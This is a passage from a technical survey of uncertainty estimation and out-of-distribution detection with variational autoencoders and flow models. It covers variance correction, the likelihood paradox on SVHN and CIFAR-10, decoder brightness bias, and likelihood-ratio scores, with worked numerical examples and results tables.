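1/s²(z) = Σₖ wₖ·exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ

The centres cₖ are points among the training codes, the weights wₖ are positive, λₖ sets how quickly a centre's influence fades with distance, and the small positive constant ζ prevents division by zero. The precision is high near a centre, but the sum approaches zero far from all of them, so the variance rises towards 1/ζ. With a single centre, w = 100, λ = 1 and ζ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 at the centre, 0.74 at a distance of 2 and 6.7 at a distance of 3.

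They fit this network after the encoder and the decoder's mean. K-means clustering finds the centres, the spread of each cluster sets λₖ, and gradient descent finds the weights. On their toy data, the variance was large outside the data and rose in the gap between two clusters. The network also improved the likelihood of held-out data. They mainly wanted to measure distances between codes. A path through a high-variance region counts as long, so the shortest paths follow the data. For the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, grouping with these distances instead of straight-line ones raised a clustering score from 78% to 94%, though this comparison does not isolate the variance's contribution.

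Detlefsen and colleagues build a similar rule into training itself. In a VAE, where the input to the decoder is a code z, their formula is

s²(z) = (1 − ν(δ(z)))·s²_net(z) + ν(δ(z))·η

The term s²_net(z) is the variance that the network predicts, and η is a fallback value chosen in advance. The distance δ(z) runs from z to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data; k-means supplies their starting positions and training adjusts them. The function ν converts the distance into a weight between 0 and 1. It is an S-shaped curve,

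ν(δ) = sigmoid((δ − 6.9γ)/γ)

where training chooses γ. At distance zero the weight is about 0.001, so the network's own prediction decides almost everything. The weight reaches one half at a distance of 6.9γ, and soon afterwards the fallback takes over.

Suppose γ is 0.2, the network predicts a variance of 0.01 everywhere, and η is 1. The formula gives a variance of about 0.011 at a representative point, 0.022 at a distance of 0.5, 0.5 at a distance of 1.4, and practically 1 at a distance of 3, where the network's overly small prediction no longer matters. But the fallback variance η is assumed rather than learned from data, and a poor choice would give a poor variance everywhere outside the training region.

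The regression experiment compared the full method with five others, including an ensemble of networks and a Gaussian process, a regression model whose uncertainty grows away from the data by construction. Only the full method followed the rising noise, avoided underestimating it and reported high variance outside the data. Another experiment used more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, where the spread across years gives a true variance for each day. The full method had the smallest error, closely followed by the ensemble and the Gaussian process, while the standard mean-and-variance network severely underestimated the spread. On the two moons data, the repaired VAE gave low variance along the crescents and high variance away from them.

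For images, they compared test log-likelihoods, averaged over three trained models with their standard errors:

| Dataset | Standard VAE | Repaired VAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,914.8 ± 2.2 | 2,018.4 ± 4.4 | 103.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 1,481.4 ± 3.7 | 1,567.2 ± 4.8 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,809.4 ± 10.3 | 1,891.4 ± 20.2 | 82.0 |
| SVHN | 3,606.3 ± 2.8 | 3,614.4 ± 7.9 | 8.1 |

The gains on the first three datasets are well beyond the standard errors, but the gain on SVHN is not. All of these scores come from test images that resemble the training data, so they are weak evidence about extrapolation. When Detlefsen and colleagues tested each component of their method separately on four regression datasets, the neighbour-based batches and the distribution over variances improved the test log-likelihood most. The distance formula contributed less, as one would expect if few test points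 lie far from the training data.

Raising the decoder's variance away from the data also changes how well the likelihood works as an OOD score. A familiar pixel with an error of 0.1 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 has a log-likelihood of 0.88 nats. An unfamiliar pixel with an error of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −11.1 nats if the decoder is overconfident and predicts the same standard deviation, but −1.0 nats if it predicts a standard deviation of 1. The unfamiliar pixel still scores lower, but by a much smaller margin. A larger variance away from the data therefore makes the variance itself a better warning, but it can make a badly reconstructed image harder to detect by its likelihood.

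Both distance rules use Euclidean distance, which becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Two codes drawn from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian are 1.8 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 100 dimensions the average is 14.1 and the standard deviation about 1, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. Detlefsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit high-dimensional data, though they note that nearest-neighbour calculations work better in practice than this suggests. They propose learning a better measure of distance.

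A rule based on distance from the codes of familiar images can't help if the encoder places an unfamiliar image among them, because the distance is then small.

### Training on generated inputs

The other approach is to train the variance on artificial inputs where there are no data. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) object that the distance-based designs are hard to tune and lack a principled basis. Their VAE uses codes as the artificial inputs, or pseudo-inputs, because only the decoder's variance needs correcting.

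They first train the encoder and the decoder's mean, then use the encoder's outputs for the training images to estimate the density of familiar codes. They draw codes from this density and move each one towards lower density with a few steps of gradient descent, which produces pseudo-inputs just outside the familiar region. Finally, they train the variance. At familiar codes, it has to fit the images. At the pseudo-inputs there is no image to fit, so the loss only penalises the KL divergence between the predicted distribution over precisions and a fixed prior. The prior serves the same purpose as the fallback η, but the network learns to return to it instead of having this behaviour built in.

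Pseudo-inputs work best close to the data. On two regression datasets, Segonne and colleagues measured how far predictions outside the training region diverged from the prior. On the white wine data, the divergence was 1.72 without pseudo-inputs, 0.94 with pseudo-inputs far from the data and 0.07 with pseudo-inputs at the boundary. On the power plant data, the figures were 0.66, 0.023 and 0.019, so the position hardly mattered there. It helps that pseudo-inputs at the boundary are enough, because examples could never cover all of the empty space.

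The extra caution can reduce accuracy on familiar images. Compared with a standard Gaussian VAE, the test log-likelihood rose from 2,216 to 2,350 on FashionMNIST, but fell from 4,305 to 4,133 on SVHN and from 2,931 to 2,669 on CIFAR-10. Segonne and colleagues suspect that the drops came from their prior, which was the same for every pixel and colour channel. The model's sampled reconstructions, which include the predicted noise, were still closer to the originals than the standard VAE's on all three datasets. The regression results show a similar trade-off. Across 12 datasets and 12 copies with a gap cut into the training data, the method had the best average log-likelihood on only two. Segonne and colleagues consider this acceptable if the uncertainty estimates become safer.

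They report better OOD detection on FashionMNIST against MNIST than the hierarchical VAEs of Havtorn and colleagues achieved. Unlike the standard test, their procedure retrains the encoder on the MNIST images at test time, so that it can find codes outside the familiar region, where the decoder's variance is high. The detector therefore needs unfamiliar images to adapt to. They also replaced the uniform prior with one whose variance grows with distance from the nearest cluster centre, so the detector still depends on distance.

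A related approach creates the artificial examples in image space. Noise-contrastive priors, introduced in 2018, add random noise to training inputs and train the network to give a wide output distribution for these noisy inputs. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Ran, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the encoder, training it to return a Gaussian for each noisy image with the same mean as for the clean image and a larger, preset variance. The decoder outputs pixel probabilities, so it has no separate variance to correct.

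Ran and colleagues use the divergence between the encoder's output and the wide distribution as the OOD score, and they report an AUROC of 1.000 for both FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The likelihood of an ordinary VAE reached only 0.035 and 0.057. But the perfect scores are not evidence that the encoder became uncertain about unfamiliar images. MNIST digits had a larger divergence than clothes, so their codes were further from the wide distribution. If the encoder had learned to widen its output for anything unfamiliar, their codes would have been closer to it. Ran and colleagues also caution that images with Gaussian noise cannot capture the characteristics of OOD data in real applications.

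### One variance for every pixel

Many researchers avoid the problem by not predicting a variance. Arvanitidis and colleagues looked informally at public VAE code and found that a constant variance of 1 was common. According to Segonne and colleagues, others fix the standard deviation at a value such as 0.1, or treat greyscale pixels as probabilities. Detlefsen and colleagues add that published samples often show only the decoder's mean, probably because the variance is meaningless.

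When the decoder's standard deviation is fixed, the chosen value has a large effect on the likelihood. If pixels lie between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation is 1, a perfect reconstruction has a log-likelihood of −0.92 nats per pixel and the worst possible one −1.42, a difference of only half a nat. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference is 50 nats per pixel.

Rybkin and colleagues learn this number instead of choosing it. They use a single variance for every pixel of every image, and calculate it directly, since the best value is the mean squared reconstruction error:

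s² = average of (x − m)² over all pixels and training images

During training they estimate the average from the current batch, and at test time they use a running average from training. A shared variance never became unstable in their experiments. It also replaces the common practice of tuning by hand the weight on the KL term, usually written β. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, changing β has the same effect as changing the variance. On SVHN the learned variance corresponded to a β of 0.006, close to 0.01, the best of five values they had tried by hand.

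Rybkin and colleagues compared a shared variance with a decoder that predicted each pixel's variance, with limits to keep it stable. On SVHN the per-pixel decoder had the higher ELBO, 3,592 against 3,333, but its samples looked much worse. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, was 114.7, compared with 27.3 for the shared variance. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, while on CelebA the shared variance was better on both measures. Rybkin and colleagues think that per-pixel variances encourage the model to fit the pixels it can predict well at the expense of the rest of the image. This would fit the 1/s² factor in the slope for the mean.

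The drawback of this stability is that the variance no longer depends on the input. It is the same for a blurred edge, a plain background and a picture unlike anything in the training set, so as an OOD score it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Rybkin and colleagues also tried a separate variance for each image, calculated from that image's squared error, but this variance contains no information beyond the reconstruction error. They consider the poor results of more detailed variances a shortcoming of current methods, because complex data will need such variances.

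Miani and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same failures. They suggest deriving uncertainty from how much a network's output varies across many plausible settings of its weights, rather than having the network predict it.

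## Why unfamiliar images can receive higher likelihood than familiar ones

Bishop's rule needs only the likelihood, whatever the decoder does with its variance, yet for some pairs of datasets it ranks the images backwards.

### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues documented this with three kinds of generative model. Most of their measurements come from Glow, which belongs to a family called flows. A flow is a network that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same size. The step is reversible, so the likelihood needs no approximation:

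log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p(z) is a standard Gaussian, and the last term, called the volume term, measures how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x.

They trained one small Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then measured bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

| Images scored | Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
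|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Unfamiliar dataset | 1.833 (MNIST) | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| A single uniform shade | 0.339 (black) | 0.589 (mid-grey) |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

On average, the CIFAR-10 model needs 1.075 fewer bits per dimension to encode a house number from SVHN than one of its own test photographs, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Histograms of the log-likelihoods show the whole SVHN collection shifted towards higher values, so a few odd images don't explain the gap. A blank grey square receives an even higher likelihood.

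The model still gives some unfamiliar images a low likelihood. It assigns random pixels almost twice the 8 bits per dimension that they would get from a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely. A third Glow model, trained on SVHN itself, reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN's test images. The CIFAR-10 model came within a third of a bit of that without being trained on house numbers, so much of what it learned must apply to images in general.

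Glow models trained on CelebA's faces also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces. Those trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Swapping the training and test datasets removed the failure: a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood. A VAE and a PixelCNN (which predicts each pixel from the ones before it) showed the same failure as Glow on both main dataset pairs.

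Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for a simple fault. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout. Averaging the likelihoods from five Glow models trained from different starting weights left the gap nearly the same. When they split the likelihood into its two terms, the volume term seemed a possible cause. It was much higher for SVHN and outweighed log p(z), which was slightly lower, as one would hope. But when they built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and so can't affect the ranking, SVHN still had higher likelihoods.

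### Equal means and smaller variance

This constant-volume Glow is simple enough to analyse on paper. The idea behind the analysis already appears in a plain Gaussian model. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, and that the model has learned exactly this. If other data have the same mean but variance v, their average log density per value is

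−½ log(2π) − v/2

With v = 0.8, the unfamiliar data score 0.1 nats higher per value than the training data, or 307 nats per image. They score higher because their values lie closer to the peak of the model's density, not because the model has made a mistake.

To apply the idea to a flow, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate log p(x) by a quadratic function around a point x₀. They assume that the familiar and unfamiliar datasets both have x₀ as their mean, so the linear part averages to zero for each. The difference between the average log-likelihoods of the unfamiliar data q and the training data p* is then

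E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_q − Σ_p*))

H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, which describes how sharply the density curves there. Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The assumption of equal means is rough but tolerable for SVHN and CIFAR-10, since no pixel's average differs by more than 38 brightness levels between them.

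In a constant-volume flow the volume term has no curvature, so H comes only from the Gaussian over codes, which curves downwards. Ignoring correlations between pixels, the result is

E_SVHN − E_CIFAR-10 ≈ (1/2σ²)(12.3·α₁² + 6.5·α₂² + 14.5·α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian over codes and each α depends on the network's weights for one colour channel. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each channel, added up over all pixel positions: 61.9 against 49.6, 59.2 against 52.7, and 68.1 against 53.6. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned.

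That would explain why neither an ensemble nor a different amount of training helped. It also fits the asymmetry, because swapping the datasets changes the sign of every difference in variance, and it fits the ImageNet results, because ImageNet has the largest variance of all the colour datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues also greyed the images by moving every pixel value towards 128, which shrinks the variance, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose.

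Nalisnick and colleagues' derivation covers only constant-volume flows. The formula leaves out the curvature that the volume term adds in an ordinary Glow model. They give no derivation for VAEs, whose likelihood is an integral over latent codes. Even for constant-volume flows, they call the approximation crude.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation directly by adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so on that explanation the likelihoods should hardly have changed. Instead, the noisy SVHN images received lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the other figures fit only if this is its standard deviation, which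 is less than two brightness levels.) Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report a similar effect. Once the noise on SVHN had a standard deviation above about 0.01, Glow's AUROC came close to 1, whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA.

Lu and colleagues used a Glow model whose volume term varies, and that term determined the ranking of CIFAR-10 images almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Their result doesn't contradict the algebra for constant-volume flows, but it rules out variance as the main reason an ordinary Glow model gives SVHN images higher likelihood. Greying the images could not have shown this, because it reduces both the overall variance and the differences between neighbouring pixels. Faint noise separates the two because it roughens smooth areas but barely changes the variance. This suggests that the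 cause is the simplicity of the images, which Kim and Yoon describe as low entropy, although neither paper tested a VAE.

### The decoder's output distribution

A VAE's decoder outputs a distribution for each pixel, and the choice of distribution can introduce an error that normalizing flows don't have. For some distributions, the highest likelihood a pixel can receive depends on its brightness.

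The clearest case is the Bernoulli distribution, the one for black-and-white pixels, where the decoder outputs the probability m that a pixel is on. Many researchers also use it for greyscale images, with x anywhere between 0 and 1, and score each pixel as

x·log m + (1 − x)·log(1 − m)

The best possible reconstruction of a pixel x is m = x. With that reconstruction, a black pixel (x = 0) scores log 1 = 0, but a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) scores log 0.5 = −0.693. Over a 28 × 28 image, a perfectly reconstructed black picture therefore scores 0 nats and a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey one about −543. The black picture would also score about −543 if the decoder reconstructed it as uniform mid-grey, with every pixel badly wrong.

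MNIST digits are mostly black background, while FashionMNIST's clothes contain many greys. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, tested an ensemble of autoencoders on these two datasets and found that an image's Bernoulli log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.81 with its share of black pixels, regardless of whether the image was familiar.

The Bernoulli formula is not a density for greyscale values, because it doesn't integrate to 1 between 0 and 1. The continuous Bernoulli distribution, introduced in 2019, corrects this by multiplying the formula by a normalizing constant, but the brightness bias remains. A mid-grey pixel can now score at most 0 nats, while a completely black pixel's score grows without limit, though very slowly, as the decoder's parameter approaches 0. At a parameter of 10⁻⁷, a black pixel scores about 2.8 nats and an all-black 28 × 28 image about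 2,180. Yong and colleagues found an even stronger correlation with black pixels, 0.87.

A Gaussian with a fixed variance has no such bias. Its best score is −½log(2πs²) for every pixel value. Yong and colleagues compared VAEs that differed in their output distribution, and Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019), in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, had made the same comparison earlier with other networks. The AUROC values for detecting the unfamiliar dataset by its likelihood score were:

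| Trained on → unfamiliar | Yong and colleagues, Bernoulli | Yong and colleagues, Gaussian | Csiszárik and colleagues, Bernoulli | Csiszárik and colleagues, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.393 | 0.987 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.604 | 0.045 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.455 | 0.973 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

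On FashionMNIST against MNIST, changing the output distribution is enough to turn failed detection into near-perfect detection. The model may learn much the same thing with either distribution. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, point out that the slope of the Bernoulli score has the same form as that of a Gaussian with variance 1, the variance Yong and colleagues used. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from how the two distributions score a reconstruction.

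On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gaussian decoder does worse than the Bernoulli decoder, even though it has no brightness bias. It almost always ranks SVHN images above CIFAR-10 images. With a fixed variance, its score depends only on the squared error, and Yong and colleagues saw that their models reconstructed the SVHN house numbers closely. The Bernoulli decoder probably does better here because its bias towards very dark and very bright pixels favours CIFAR-10, whose pixel values vary more. The failures on the two dataset pairs therefore have different causes, and a method that fixes the one on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST may not help with the one on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

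Csiszárik and colleagues assumed that Nalisnick and colleagues used a Bernoulli distribution in their VAEs, but the original paper names a categorical one. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) also chose a categorical decoder in *Likelihood Regret*, following earlier VAE experiments. The choice matters because a categorical decoder assigns a separate probability to each of the 256 brightness levels. If it were certain of the right level, it would score log 1 = 0 whatever the level, so in theory it has no brightness bias.

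In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) trained a categorical VAE on CelebA and gave it images of a single uniform shade. The likelihood was high for black and white and lower for the greys in between. They attribute this to the limits of the brightness scale. For example, if a decoder can predict a pixel's brightness only to within four levels either way and spreads its probability evenly over those levels, a mid-grey pixel has nine possible levels and scores log(1/9) = −2.20. A black pixel has only five, because no level lies below 0, and scores log(1/5) = −1.61. An all-black 28 × 28 image would therefore score about 460 nats higher than a mid-grey one.

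### Subtracting the score of a perfect reconstruction

Since the best available score depends on the image, Chauhan and colleagues subtract it:

corrected score = log p(x) − log p(x | perfect reconstruction)

For a Bernoulli decoder, the quantity to subtract is the sum of x·log x + (1 − x)·log(1 − x) over the pixels. The black picture and the mid-grey picture above then both have a reconstruction score of 0.

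The correction can also reverse the ranking of imperfect reconstructions. Suppose the decoder reconstructs a grey pixel on a shirt, with true value 0.5, as 0.6, and a black pixel beside a digit, with true value 0, as 0.1. Both are off by 0.1. The uncorrected scores are −0.714 for the shirt pixel and −0.105 for the digit pixel, so the digit pixel looks far more likely. Subtracting the best possible score for each pixel, −0.693 and 0, leaves −0.020 and −0.105, so the shirt pixel now scores higher.

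A continuous Bernoulli decoder needs a short numerical search to find the parameter that would reproduce each pixel value. For a categorical decoder, Chauhan and colleagues use the training images to build a lookup table of the average probability that the decoder gave to the correct brightness level, for each level and colour channel. None of this requires unfamiliar data or retraining the VAE. The result is no longer a log-likelihood, because a density divided by something that depends on x need not integrate to 1, but an OOD score doesn't have to be a log-likelihood.

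### Stretching the contrast

Contrast also biases the likelihood, in addition to brightness. When Chauhan and colleagues trained a continuous Bernoulli VAE on CelebA, it gave high likelihoods to German traffic signs. Among the faces, it gave the highest likelihoods to those that stood out sharply against a dark background. A categorical decoder had the opposite bias because it reconstructed high-contrast images less accurately. Subtracting a correction that assumes perfect reconstruction cannot remove this second bias.

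Chauhan and colleagues therefore bring all images to a similar contrast before scoring them. For each image they find the brightness a below which 5% of its pixel values lie, and the range r between that point and the brightness below which 95% lie. Every pixel value x becomes

(x − a)/r, cut off at 0 and 1

If an image's values lie mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, contrast stretching changes a pixel of 0.4 to 0.25 and one of 0.8 to 1. The variances of the different datasets then overlap much more. Stretching also cancels the greying that Nalisnick and colleagues used to raise likelihoods, because an image and its greyed copy become identical, apart from rounding.

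This comes at a price, because the detector can no longer see contrast at all and may miss fog or a failing camera.

### How far the corrections help

Chauhan and colleagues used four greyscale datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, handwritten letters and hand signs) and five colour datasets (SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, and cars seen by surveillance cameras). They trained a VAE on each and tested it against every other dataset in its group, plus images of random noise, which is a much broader test than the usual one or two pairs of datasets. They repeated each training six times, with three sets of starting weights on each of two splits of the data, and averaged the results.

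For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the corrected score reached an AUROC of 1. For the CelebA model, the uncorrected likelihood's AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across the unfamiliar datasets, excluding random noise. Correction and stretching together raised them to between 0.85 and 0.88. Most of the other models also improved.

Contrast stretching was essential, particularly for colour images. It helped even when Chauhan and colleagues applied it only at test time, to a VAE trained on unaltered images. Randomly varying the brightness and contrast of the training images, so that the VAE might learn to ignore both, did not really improve detection and sometimes made it slightly worse.

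Even with both corrections, the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 had AUROC values of only 0.37 to 0.66, again excluding noise. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that the cause was the variety of its images, which range from frogs to ships, so they trained separate VAEs on aeroplanes, ships, frogs and deer. Average AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.20, which supports their explanation, but it remained lower than for the other colour datasets.

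Chauhan and colleagues suggest that position also affects likelihood. A VAE's decoder has to put every feature in the right place, so the VAE learns where things are as well as what they are. Faces in CelebA are always near the centre, while a frog in CIFAR-10 can be anywhere. To check this, they shifted traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, flipped faces and turned cars on their side. In each case, the VAE trained on that kind of image gave the altered versions a lower likelihood. Whether this counts as an error depends on the use. A motorway camera should raise an alarm for a car on its side, but not for a sign slightly to the left of its usual position.

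Removing brightness and contrast thus fixes the failure on greyscale images and much of the problem with well-aligned colour images, but it does not make likelihood reliable for varied photographs.

### Training on negative examples

The corrections above change only the score, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues change how the VAE is trained. They argue that we should expect the codes of unfamiliar images to be near the prior too, because the ELBO pulls the code of every training image towards it.

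*Resultant* (2024) argues that a VAE may also overestimate likelihoods when the codes of all its training images, taken together, do not follow the prior. The paper analyses a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder on data that form several clusters, and finds this mismatch even at the best fit.

Csiszárik and colleagues add a set of negative examples x̄ and a second prior p̄(z) for their codes. Training then minimises

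−ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x̄) ‖ p̄(z))

The second prior is a Gaussian with the same covariance as the first but a different mean. For greyscale images, whose codes have ten entries, the two means differ by 8 in every entry. A code distribution that matches the second prior has a KL divergence of ½ × 10 × 8² = 320 nats from the first, which lowers the ELBO by that amount. Reconstruction should also get worse, because the decoder isn't trained on codes from that region.

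The negative examples came from a third dataset, separate from the familiar and unfamiliar ones. With handwritten letters as negatives, a Bernoulli VAE trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 1.00, up from 0.46. With a Gaussian decoder, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.25 to 0.93. All values are averages over five runs.

The results depend on which images are used as negatives. When letters were the familiar data and digits the unfamiliar data, using clothes as negatives left the Bernoulli AUROC at 0.58. A network learns little from clothes about how letters differ from digits. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, using random noise as negatives gave 0.47, and using training images with added noise gave 0.44, no better than the ordinary VAE. Noise is so easy to recognise that the encoder can reject it without learning anything about other kinds of image.

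When no suitable third dataset exists, Csiszárik and colleagues use images that the VAE itself generates as negatives. The encoder learns to map these images to the second prior, while the decoder learns to generate images that the encoder will map to the first. This competition should make the generated images more like the real ones and therefore more useful for training. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gaussian VAE reached 0.84 this way without outside data. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the Bernoulli VAE improved from 0.46 to 0.70, but the Gaussian VAE, which already worked, fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

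These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Csiszárik and colleagues chose how far to shift the second prior by trying several distances on the same dataset pairs they use for their main results, FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

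## Removing low-level detail from the score

Correcting for brightness and contrast did not make likelihood reliable on varied photographs, and the tests with faint noise suggested that the simplicity of an image was a cause of the problem. A broader hypothesis, which would explain both results, is that most of an image's likelihood depends on how well the model predicts edges, texture and other local variation that many datasets share. The subject of the image would then contribute too little to the total to affect the ranking much.

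If so, a density model can work properly and still assign high likelihood to an unfamiliar image. Havtorn and colleagues call this expected and even desirable. A model that has learned to predict edges in photographs of animals should also predict the edges of house numbers. But a detector then needs a score that leaves out the features the images share.

### Simple images and short files

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared the likelihoods that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to twelve datasets. As in Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, images of a single colour scored highest and random pixels lowest. Handwritten characters, digits and clothes scored next highest, and traffic signs scored second lowest.

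The ideal measure of an image's complexity would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Serrà and colleagues instead used the size of a losslessly compressed file, which gives an upper limit. With PNG files, the correlation between file size and Glow's log-likelihood was −0.94. The single-colour and random-pixel images probably strengthen this correlation, because they lie at the two extremes. Still, PNG file size alone, used as an OOD score, gave an AUROC of 0.077 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood, although PNG compression involves no training on either dataset.

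In another experiment, they took images of random pixels and replaced larger and larger blocks, up to the whole image, with the block's average colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They attribute this to falling complexity, but averaging also pulls pixel values towards mid-grey, so this experiment, unlike the faint-noise tests, can't separate complexity from low variance.

### Subtracting a second log-likelihood

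Suppose that a second model, p₀, captures local variation but not what the images depict. Subtracting its log-likelihood should remove the shared part:

log-likelihood ratio = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

A low ratio marks an image as unfamiliar. For a hypothetical example of how much this could help, suppose local variation gives the log-likelihoods of both familiar and unfamiliar images a standard deviation of 1,000 nats, while unfamiliar content lowers them by only 100 nats. The means are then 0.1 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.53. If the second model predicts the local part well enough to reduce the standard deviation to 50 nats, and the 100-nat difference remains, the means are two standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.92.

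The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives another reason to use a ratio. If unfamiliar images followed p₀, this ratio would be the best possible score. Choosing a second model therefore means guessing what unfamiliar images look like, even if none are used in training.

### A background model trained on corrupted inputs

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input into a background part x_B, which follows general statistics of the data, and a semantic part x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the training set. They assume that the two parts are independent, so that

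log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

If the main model and the background model predict x_B equally well, the x_B terms cancel in the ratio and only the semantic part remains. The method doesn't require labels showing which pixels belong to which part.

The background model is a second copy of the network, trained on corrupted data. Each pixel in the training data has probability μ of having its value replaced with a different one chosen at random. With μ = 0.1, this changes about 78 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a shoe, which should damage the shape of the shoe more than the general statistics of the picture. Values of μ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of the experiments. A penalty on large weights helps stop the background model from learning the finer patterns.

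The image experiments used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. On FashionMNIST, its likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the background contributed most to the likelihood, while the object contributed most to the ratio. Using the ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The FashionMNIST images with the lowest ratios showed clothes with rare patterns, such as striped dresses, so the score would probably flag some unusual in-distribution items.

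Ren and colleagues also tested the idea on DNA, where it is useful because a classifier that identifies bacteria from short pieces of DNA will meet many species that nobody has described. Using 250-letter sequences, they trained a model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a sequence is new. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. The ratio was much less sensitive to that share and reached 0.755, while the best classifier-based method they tried reached 0.697. The gain is much smaller than on images, but the test is closer to real use because the new classes are related to the known ones.

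Ren and colleagues chose the value of μ using other unfamiliar data: pictures of letters for the FashionMNIST experiment, greyed photographs for the CIFAR-10 experiment, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA experiment. Havtorn and colleagues object that the corruption itself also reflects knowledge of how the familiar and unfamiliar data differ.

### File length as the second model

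Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using a compressor. If a compressor needs L(x) bits per dimension for an image, it behaves like a probability model that needs the same number of bits. Their score is

S(x) = bits per dimension under the trained model − L(x)

and a higher value is more suspicious. For example, the small Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needs 3.46 bits per dimension for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.39 for an average house number. Suppose a compressor needs 5 bits for the photograph and 3 for the house number. The photograph then scores −1.54 and the house number −0.61, so the house number is now the more suspicious of the two. Glow predicts it well, but improves less on a general-purpose compressor.

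FLIF, a modern image compressor, raised the AUROC of Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. Part of this smaller gain may be an artefact, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the familiar group. When they treated CIFAR-10 test photographs as unfamiliar, the score gave an AUROC of 0.618 instead of 0.5.

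The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Havtorn and colleagues conclude that no compressor is best for every kind of unfamiliar data, and that any choice involves assumptions about the data.

### Why both ratios weaken on VAEs

Neither of these papers tested a VAE. The *Likelihood Regret* paper did so with Xiao, Yan and Amit's categorical VAEs and found both methods much less dependable. The AUROC values were:

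| Trained on → unfamiliar | Likelihood | Background ratio | File length (PNG) | File length (JPEG2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.553 |
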